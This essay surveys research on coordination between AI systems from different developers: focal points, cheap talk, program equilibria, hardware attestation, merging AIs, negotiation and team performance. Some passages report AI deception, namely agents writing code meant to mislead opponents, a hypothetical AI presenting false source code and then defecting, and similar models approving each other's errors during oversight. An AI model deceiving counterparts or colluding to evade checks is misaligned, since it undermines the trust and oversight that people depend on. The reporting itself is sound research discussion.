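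Even with a complete list, other-play may leave a tie between strategies. Suppose there are three levers, two that give a reward of 1.0 and one that gives 0.5. Choosing one of the first two gives an even chance of 1.0, and choosing the third gives a certain 0.5, so other-play rates both strategies equally. If two developers' agents break the tie differently, they score nothing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a two-stage lever game to prove that other-play falls short unless all agents settle on the same class of strategies, and proposes adding a tie-breaking rule.

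### Learning about a partner during the task

An agent has an easier problem if it can watch its partner and adapt. Peter Stone and three other computer scientists described this problem in 2010 as *ad hoc teamwork*, meaning collaboration without prior coordination. A typical example is a robot that joins an existing football team. It has to work out its teammates' habits and abilities during the match, and it can't assume that they were built to play with strangers. In Hu and colleagues' setting, by contrast, agents don't change their strategy after training, but they can count on a partner that was also designed to work with strangers.

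Agents can learn some conventions quickly from feedback. A van that goes to the wrong gate once can reverse its code and be right from then on. In the lever game, an agent whose partner never changes levers can match it by copying its last choice. But if both agents copy each other, they swap levers and miss again. If each instead tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, exactly one of them switches half the time, so they need two more rounds on average to match.

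Ad hoc teamwork therefore resembles the trial and error that Goldreich, Juba and Sudan analysed, and its first mistakes can be just as expensive.

### Language models that cannot talk

The options in real tasks usually have names, which people can use to coordinate without communicating. When people are asked to choose the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, they often pick 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. Language models learn from human text, so models from different developers could have learned the same focal points.

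Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested this with 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions told each model that it would score only if another language model chose the same option. Aharon and colleagues then calculated the chance that two answers drawn at random from a pool would match:

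CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here mⱼ is the number of answers for option j, and n is the total number of answers. The score is CI multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. If ten answers to a question with five options split six to four, CI is 42/90 = 0.47 and the score is 2.3.

| Average score when asked to coordinate | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
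| Amsterdam questions | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Each column for models pools the answers of two or three large models from one family, and these answers matched at least about as often as people's did. A mixed pool of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI models agreed less. It was competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from different developers therefore seem to match less often than models from the same family. The true difference may be larger, because Aharon and colleagues measured agreement within a pool rather than between live partners, and even the mixed pool must contain many pairs of answers from the same model.

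The option that stood out to the models often differed from the one people chose. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. Offered money, chocolate, champagne, a trophy or nothing, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. When nothing stood out, models tended to take the first option on the list, and some wrote that another language model would probably do the same. That works only if both partners see the list in the same order, but the experimenters had shuffled it. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B sometimes wrote long justifications and still chose the first option.

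One remedy, which resembles other-play, is to tell models to choose the option most unlike the others. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, models told to do this nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They scored 4.75 out of a possible 5 when they had to guess another model's choice, but only 2.86 on the same question when told to coordinate. Another remedy was to tell the models that they and their partner came from Nottingham, which raised the average score on the Nottingham questions to 2.66 for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen. Both remedies depend on a small convention, since all partners must get the same hint in advance.

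### What conversation adds

Partners that can talk don't have to guess what each other will do. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in a survival game where three agents explore, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish what another has started. On the hardest setting, teams of three copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with messages earned 17.5% of the possible reward for coordination, compared with 5.3% without messages. Teams of the smaller Gemma-4-31B earned 8.8% with messages and 3.8% without. Rewards for other tasks changed much less. The agents used their messages mainly to agree on a target, assign jobs and set the timing.

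Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams, all of which could exchange messages. The table compares each team's coordination reward with the reward each of its three members earned when teamed with copies of itself. The mixed-team figures in the first four rows are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Mixed team | Average of the three teams of copies | Lowest of the three | Mixed team |
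|---|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | 7.2% | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B | 10.2% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | 9.6% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (as warrior), two sizes of Gemma 4 | 11.9% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| The same three models, Gemini as miner | 11.9% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

Every mixed team coordinated less well than the average of its members' own teams, by 3.3 points overall. That average may be too high a standard, because one weak member can spoil a task that needs all three. But three of the six mixed teams did no better than the weakest of their members' own teams, which suggests that a mismatch between the models also played a part. The smallest and largest losses were both in teams made up only of Google models, so having the same developer didn't prevent a loss. Most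 teams played only ten games, and Tessera and colleagues regard the results as initial evidence. They removed messages only from teams of copies, so the experiment doesn't show how much mixed teams gained from talking.

*LangCoop* (2025) used a driving simulation to pair a car run by GPT-4o-mini with one run by either Gemini 2.0 or Llama 3.2. Both pairs drove better and completed more of their routes when the cars exchanged messages in ordinary language.

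Conversation can also create a new mismatch, because the partners need conventions for the conversation itself. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave two models copies of the same 6 × 6 maze, each with different squares hidden. The models could talk in any way they liked, but they had to find a route together and agree on every move. Most models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when solving the maze alone with both maps.

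Two models with identical weights can still interpret the same notation differently. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one wrote (1,2) to mean row 1, column 2, while the other read it as column 1, row 2. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), were the same squares under both readings, so the models had no early sign that anything was wrong.

Mixed pairs usually performed no better than their stronger member did with a copy of itself, and some did worse than either member did with a copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, both did better with copies of themselves than with each other. Copies also disagreed less often, with odds of a dispute 0.6 times those of mixed pairs. If half of mixed conversations contained a dispute, about 38% of conversations between copies would. When disputes arose, copies and mixed pairs were about equally likely to argue over strategy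 or the meaning of terms rather than facts about the maze.

Which model spoke first also mattered. Davidson and colleagues scored each attempt by the fraction of the way to the goal that the pair covered, so reaching it scored 1. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 began, it explained how it numbered rows and columns, described its map and asked for the missing squares. When it replied to GPT-4.1 mini, it partly copied the weaker model's style and didn't try to establish the whole map.

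Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took its place. This greatly improved the weaker models' results, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have given them the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less, because by then the weaker models had settled into their own way of communicating. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may open a conversation more carefully without help.

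An equally useful opening for systems A and B would settle the time zone and the meaning of "completed" before the first order. An Agora protocol document could also settle these, but Agora's agents would write it too late to help with the first van.

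## Agreements between systems with different aims

If A and B have settled the time zone and the meaning of "completed", A will understand B's reply that Thursday's van has no room. But understanding the reply gives A no reason to believe it, because B would lose nothing by giving a false one. Systems with different aims can still convey some information just by talking. They could rely on each other much more if they could read each other's code, prove what they are running, or hand the decision to a system they had built together, but each of these is hard with neural networks.

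### What a biased sender can credibly report

Economists call messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check *cheap talk*. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver needs to know, while the receiver takes an action that affects both. Suppose A knows how long it will take to load a van. Any time from 0 to 60 minutes is equally likely, and B has to decide how long to reserve the van for. B wants to reserve exactly the loading time, but A would like three minutes more as a safety margin. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the time reserved and the time it wants:

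B's loss = (y − m)²
A's loss = (y − m − b)²

Here m is the loading time, y is the time B reserves, and b is A's bias, which is 3 minutes, or 1/20 of the whole range.

A can't credibly report the exact time. If B believed the number, A would add three minutes to it. B would expect this and subtract three, so A would add six, and so on. But A can credibly report a range, and B then reserves the middle of it. This works if A has no reason to name the wrong range, so when the loading time falls on the border between two ranges, A must be indifferent between them. The time A wants, which is the border plus b (three minutes), must therefore lie halfway between the two reservations. This makes each range 4b, or 12 minutes, longer than the one below it. Three such ranges fit into an hour.

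| A's report | Loading time | B reserves |
|---|---|---|
| short | 0 to 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| medium | 8 to 28 minutes | 18 minutes |
| long | 28 to 60 minutes | 44 minutes |

If loading takes 7 minutes, A wants 10. Reporting "short" gets it 4 minutes and reporting "medium" gets it 18. Because 4 is closer to 10, A truthfully reports "short". If loading takes 9 minutes, A wants 12, which is closer to 18, so "medium" is the better report.

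Four ranges would need at least 0 + 12 + 24 + 36 = 72 minutes, so three is the maximum. In general, if b is the bias as a fraction of the whole range, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Here b is 1/20, so the expression equals 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the range, here 15 minutes, A can't credibly report anything. Communication may fail completely even with a small bias, because if B ignores A's reports, A has no reason to make them informative, and B is then right to ignore them.

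With three ranges, B's typical error is about 7.6 minutes, compared with 17 minutes if A sends nothing. The vagueness also hurts A, whose own typical error is about 8 minutes. If B could trust A's exact figures, the reservation would always be just three minutes shorter than A wants, so A would gain from being able to prove its honesty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one extreme and *verifiable disclosure*, where a party can withhold information but can't lie, as the other. If A could prove its loading times, B could assume that any time A withheld was short, which would push A to disclose the true figure.

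### Programs that read each other

A promise to be honest is also cheap talk. Suppose A and B each choose whether to give the other accurate or exaggerated figures. The table shows A's score first, then B's.

| | B is accurate | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A is accurate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A exaggerates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A and B each score more by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call being accurate "cooperating" and exaggerating "defecting."

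Programs have an option that people lack, because a program can read another program as a file before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who each submit a program to make the choice for them. Suppose both submit this one:

```
IF my program = the other program THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and both players score 3. If B's owner submits anything else, A's program defects and B scores at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, a situation Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*.

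He also proved that every outcome the players could produce by their choices, including random choices, is the result of some program equilibrium if everyone gets at least the score that the others could hold them down to. This works because each program can check the other texts and punish any player whose text is different. In the table, each player can hold the other down to 1. A lopsided agreement is therefore also possible, in which A always cooperates and B does so only half the time, giving 1.5 to A and 4 to B. The theorem doesn't determine which of these agreements A and B should choose.

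Comparing program texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes the programs defect against each other. Systems from different developers would almost never have matching texts.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms are sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return.

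It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Let P be the statement "A's FairBot cooperates" and Q the statement "B's FairBot cooperates", and write □ for "there is a proof that". The argument has four steps:

1. If there is a proof of Q, A's program finds it and cooperates, so □Q → P. In the same way, □P → Q.
2. A proof of "P and Q" contains a proof of each, so □(P and Q) → (P and Q).
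3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, applies to any statement X. If the axioms prove □X → X, they also prove X itself.
4. The axioms therefore prove "P and Q". Both programs find proofs and cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate, though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and has no matching rule for a proof of defection. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, provided these share a suitable common core.

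FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could score 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious flaw and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but takes advantage of programs that always cooperate. A haulage firm might not want its system to take advantage of trusting customers in the same way.

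Searching for proofs by trying every text is hopelessly slow, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 7 × 10⁷³ texts of 50 symbols. Barasz and colleagues say that a FairBot that limits the length of proofs still cooperates with other such FairBots if the limit is high enough, but acknowledge that these programs are often very inefficient. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents a version of the theory for programs with limited resources, with proofs that a computer can check.

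Running the other program is simpler than proving something about it, but two programs that run each other never finish. Each program can avoid this by cooperating 5% of the time without running the other, and otherwise running the other and copying what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 programs on average, and every program in the chain copies the cooperation at its end. A program that always defects would average 1.2 points against this one. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents. They consider such programs relatively robust because these programs treat any two opponents that act the same way alike.

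None of this carries over easily to neural networks. If B's owner handed over all 27 billion weights of its model, A could read every one and still not know whether B will keep a promise, because nobody knows how to derive a proof about honesty from weights. Text comparison would work between copies of one model, but the compared text would have to include the instructions each owner had given its copy.

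### Language models as readers of code

A and B could avoid this difficulty by each writing a short program to make the decision, which the other could read in place of the weights. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read such programs. The researchers gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs, and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

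The best model misjudged about one program in eight, although these programs came from a public library and weren't written to fool it. The test was also easier than A's problem, because A has to predict how B's program will treat A's own program, whose behavior may depend on B's program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents write programs for ten rounds. Each program received the other's code when it ran, and between rounds each agent could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. One type of agent just maximised its score, another did so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a third used deception when it helped. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coloured coins on a grid and lose two points whenever the opponent takes one of theirs.

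Only the deceptive agents often wrote code mainly to mislead, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. Programs inspected each other's code most in the first round, and later relied more on how the opponent had played. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, the purely self-interested agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. Being able to read the code was evidently not enough for honest agents to prevail. All the agents were copies of one model, Kimi-K2, so the experiment doesn't show how well models from different developers read each other's programs.

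Human programmers have had similar trouble. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the most successful programs ignored it. A later tournament let programs safely run their opponents' code instead of analysing it.

Language models sometimes cooperate without seeing any code. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had models share network capacity in one game and choose how much to produce for a market in another. The models tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and described a situation where both could gain. Yao and colleagues caution that the results depend on the prompt and the model. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better were more likely to defect in games played only once.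 Models that reason better may therefore need firmer guarantees for a single order, since they are more likely to work out that breaking a promise benefits them.

### Whether the code shown is the code running

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs to one computer, which runs them as written, but A and B run on their owners' machines, so B could show A one program and run another. In the discussion *Proof of Collusion*, a participant called Nisan describes an AI that writes a cooperative program, presents it as its own source code, and defects once the other side has cooperated. He suggests preventing this by combining secure enclaves (protected areas of a chip), secure boot (a check on the software a machine starts with), audits of chip factories, and proofs about the chip's design.

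The basic technique is *hardware attestation*. In a typical design, the maker puts a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When B's machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. A then sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. A checks the certificate, the signature, and whether the hash matches the program B showed. Because the number is new each time, B can't reuse an old reply.

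This certifies that a chip with a genuine key loaded software with a certain hash. It doesn't show that this software controls the vans. If B's owner can cancel bookings from another machine, the software A has checked might have no control over whether a van arrives. The certification also doesn't show that the software gets true information about which vans are free.

If A and B use different makers' chips, each owner has to trust the maker of the other's chips to have kept its signing keys secret, left no back door, and designed a chip whose key nobody can extract, not even an owner with physical access. Firms in rival countries might refuse to extend that trust. The two developers also need to agree on what hash to expect, because the same model needs different low-level software on each make of chip. A can't get around these problems by rerunning B's answers on its own chips, because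 rounding differs between the two makes.

Attestation does not reveal B's intentions. If B's program has ten lines, A can read them and know what B will do, but if B is a neural network, a matching hash shows only which weights it is running. An independent laboratory could test the model and publish its hash, so that A could confirm it was dealing with the tested model without seeing the weights. The hash would also have to cover the instructions B's owner had given it. Even then, the tests might have missed a situation in which B would break the agreement.

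### Building a joint successor

Two systems could also merge into one. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each side hides information. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai argued that AIs could merge without this lasting problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their aims and transferring all their information and assets to it.

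The original AIs would need to check the new one only once, while it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that couldn't merge might modify themselves to share a combined aim, with a trusted third party verifying the change. That process could stop at two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

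In 2019 Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He argued that merged AIs would no longer need laws to keep peace among themselves, which would matter to people who hoped to live under the same laws. He also thought that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that doesn't. Developers who want their AI to remain competitive would then have to preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, along with the rest of its abilities.

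Building the successor in full view solves the problem of a system that shows one program and runs another, but the parents may still not understand what they have built. If the successor is a neural network, both parents could approve every training example and still not know what it will pursue. Either might also slip in examples that favour its own side in rare situations. A parent could also claim to have handed everything over while keeping some assets or a running copy of itself. Present language models have no separate, readable list of aims to average, so Dai's argument concerns possible future systems whose aims can be written down and checked.

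Even if those problems were solved, A and B would still have to decide how much weight the successor should give to each side's aims. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if both sides have the same beliefs, a successor should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities (numbers that measure how much each side values an outcome). Any other policy could be improved for one side without a loss to the other. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) showed that this result no longer holds when the two sides' beliefs differ.

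In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks the robot's sensors have a 90% chance of showing a red tint on the cake and a 10% chance of showing a green one, while Bob believes the opposite. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, although one of them will get nothing.

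More generally, an efficient successor's weight for party j must change in proportion to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far)

where wⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that party j's beliefs gave to what the successor has observed. Suppose the warehouse expects a rush order on 80% of days, and the haulage firm expects one on 40%. Every day with a rush order doubles the warehouse's weight relative to the haulage firm's. If they start out equal, five such days in a row shift the ratio to 32 to 1, so the successor gives 97% of the weight to the warehouse's aims. Desai and colleagues compare this to settling a bet. The party with the better predictions gains influence over what the successor tries to achieve, even though good predictions don't make its aims any more worthwhile.

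They tested a simple successor on a simulated frozen lake. One owner believed that every move would succeed and wanted the successor to reach goal 1. The other believed that moves failed 20% of the time and wanted it to reach goal 2. On a lake where moves never failed, the successor set out for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Such a run is about six times as likely if moves never fail, since 0.8⁸ is 0.17. On a slippery lake, the first owner had considered slips impossible, so the first slip permanently reduced that owner's weight to zero.

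In both cases, the losing owner could see its prospects worsen sharply while the successor was still moving, and Desai and colleagues note that a party in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation. An agreement that looks good to both sides at the start therefore still needs enforcement. The theorem also assumes that both parties know the successor's policy, which would be hard to ensure with a neural network.

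### Bargaining across developers

The theorem does not set the starting weights, so the parties have to bargain over them, as they do over which agreement their programs should enforce under Tennenholtz's theorem. Language models from different developers can already bargain fairly well in ordinary text.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. Each pair negotiated 240 times, and another 240 with the roles swapped, with different types of buyer, levels of patience and first proposers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro always reached a deal, never accepted a loss-making one, and lost only 1.25 percentage points of efficiency, a measure of how much of the possible joint gain they achieved. The loss was 3.50 points for Gemini-3-Pro with Qwen3-Max and 4.88 points for GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max. Almost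 all of the loss came from poorly chosen contract terms rather than failed or loss-making deals. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three loss-making deals, so a weakness in that model seems a better explanation than a mismatch between developers.

Earlier models showed more signs of a mismatch. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models generally reached deals more often with opponents from their own series. This was especially true of the Gemini models, and GPT-4o mini was the exception. But a high deal rate isn't always an advantage. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), some small models closed many deals with small profits, while GPT-4o mini had the highest profit rate but completed few deals.

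The stronger model can also take more of the gain. *The Automated but Risky Game* compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. Size is a less reliable guide across developers, since *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* found a clear trend only within the Gemini series. If the haulage firm uses a weaker negotiator than the warehouse, it may get worse terms in every contract without either system lying.

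These results concern the terms that models agree on, not whether they keep them, and a good price is worth little to A if the van never comes. For now, the owners can make their systems' promises believable by signing an ordinary contract. The contract can penalise false confirmations, for example by requiring the haulage firm to pay £200 if B confirms a van for Thursday and the van doesn't arrive. As with the commitments Singh proposed, a court can judge B by what it did, without examining its weights.

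## How well teams of different models perform

Connecting A and B is worthwhile only if they achieve more together than the better of the two would alone. Whether language models do so depends heavily on the task. Teams do well when the members can work on separate parts of a task at the same time, or when each is better at a different job. On many other tasks they do no better than a single model, and sometimes much worse.

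A team can outperform its best member for three reasons. Its members may have *different information*, for example if A has the warehouse inventory and B has the locations of the vans. They may have *different skills*, for example if A is better at making plans and B at carrying them out. The team may also do *more computation*, because ten models generate more text than one does. Extra computation is not a reason to connect different systems, since the owner of a single model could run it longer or ask it the same question several times. A fair test therefore gives the single model as much computation as the whole team.

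Different information is the clearest case, because A could not work out where B's vans are, however much computation it did. When researchers split the evidence for a question between two models, passing internal states from one to the other often raised the score. Copies of a model that learn from separate data gain in a similar way by averaging their weights. Most experiments on teams give every member access to the same information, so they mainly test skills and computation.

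### What averaging can achieve

One way to combine systems is to ask them all the same question and average their answers. Suppose several systems estimate how long it will take to load a van. Averaging cancels out many of their errors if those errors are unrelated, but it helps much less if the systems tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The error of the average is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n² products. Of these, n are the square of a single system's error, and the other n(n − 1) combine the errors of two systems. On average, a combined product is r times as large as a square. The variance (the average squared error) is therefore

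[n + n(n − 1)r] / n² = r + (1 − r)/n

times that of one system. The table shows the typical error of the average in minutes.

| Number of systems | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| no limit | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

With r = 0.6 and ten systems, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64, so 64% of the variance remains, compared with 10% for ten uncorrelated systems. Adding more systems cannot bring the remaining variance below 60% when r = 0.6.

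The formula also assumes that all the systems are equally good. If A is typically wrong by 5 minutes and B by 10, their plain average is wrong by 5.6 minutes even when their errors are unrelated, which is worse than using A alone. Giving A more weight fixes this, but only if the errors are different enough. In this example, once r exceeds 0.5, giving B any weight makes the estimate worse.

### How often models make the same mistakes

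In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
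| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages are not values of r. The HELM figure would result if two mistaken models gave the same answer for a shared reason 40% of the time and otherwise guessed among the wrong options. The shared reason could be an error in their training texts or a wrong option that looks convincing, and either would make a majority vote less useful.

A third test by Kim, Garg and colleagues comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Averaging ten such models would leave 69% of a single model's error variance. The true correlation may be lower, because a mistake in a human rating counts as an error for every model and so raises the measured correlation.

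Models from the same company shared more mistakes on multiple-choice questions, as did models with the same underlying design. Pairs of accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of less accurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure, which they call CAPA:

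CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 49% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

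Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and changing the network design didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

Models that make similar mistakes are also worse at checking each other. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others, all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). So although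 similarity helps two models understand each other, if B checks A's delivery plan with a similar model, it may approve the mistakes A is most likely to make.

Both of these studies predate the current models, but newer work suggests that mixing models still reduces the problem. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated the maximum number of independent agents a debating team can be worth, regardless of its size. On three sets of difficult questions, the limit was 1.2 to 1.7 for uniform teams and 1.8 to 2.9 for mixed ones. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that choosing models partly for their different errors consistently produced better teams than choosing the same number of models for quality alone.

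### One agent against several

Averaging makes little use of a team if the members could divide the work instead. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and in the main experiment each team consisted of copies of one model. There were four kinds of team:

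- *Independent*: three agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
- *Centralised*: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return.
- *Decentralised*: three agents debate for several rounds.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator assigns the work, but the agents can also message each other.

The table shows average success rates for single agents and two of the team types. Three figures for independent teams are calculated from the relative changes reported in the paper.

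| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

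Decentralised teams did best on web research (35%) and office work (66%). Across all tasks and team types, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, but individual changes ranged from −70% to +81%.

The financial questions suited a team because they had parts that could be worked on in parallel. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. But in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages about these unnecessary jobs.

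It is less certain how well this experiment controls for extra computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues state that single agents and teams used the same number of tokens. But they also report that single agents and centralised teams both succeeded on about 46% of tasks overall, and that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. These statements can't all be true. Their settings also allowed a single agent 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The losses are more convincing, since a lack of computation can't explain why a team with more of it did worse.

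Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Three newer models fit this pattern on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while two Gemini 3.0 models rose from about 35% to about 49%. The office tasks don't fit, because decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 63%. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. When the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They cite a different result as robust, that tasks that are easy for single agents also tend to be easy for teams.

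A more tightly controlled comparison found almost no benefit from a team. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used an automatic search to improve either one agent or a team with separate roles, such as planner and executor. The model's weights stayed the same, and both versions made the same number of calls to the language model. On 134 household tasks in a text game, the team completed two more tasks than the single agent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points that could easily be chance. When the team could use two to three times as much computation, both completed 73.9% of the tasks.

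*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 90.2% improvement that Anthropic reported for its research system when several agents replaced one. But the agents together used several times as many tokens as the single agent, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain one agent could have achieved with as many tokens.

### The cost of coordination

In the experiment by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent teams needed 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Averaged over team types, the number of turns grew with the number of agents n roughly as

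2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

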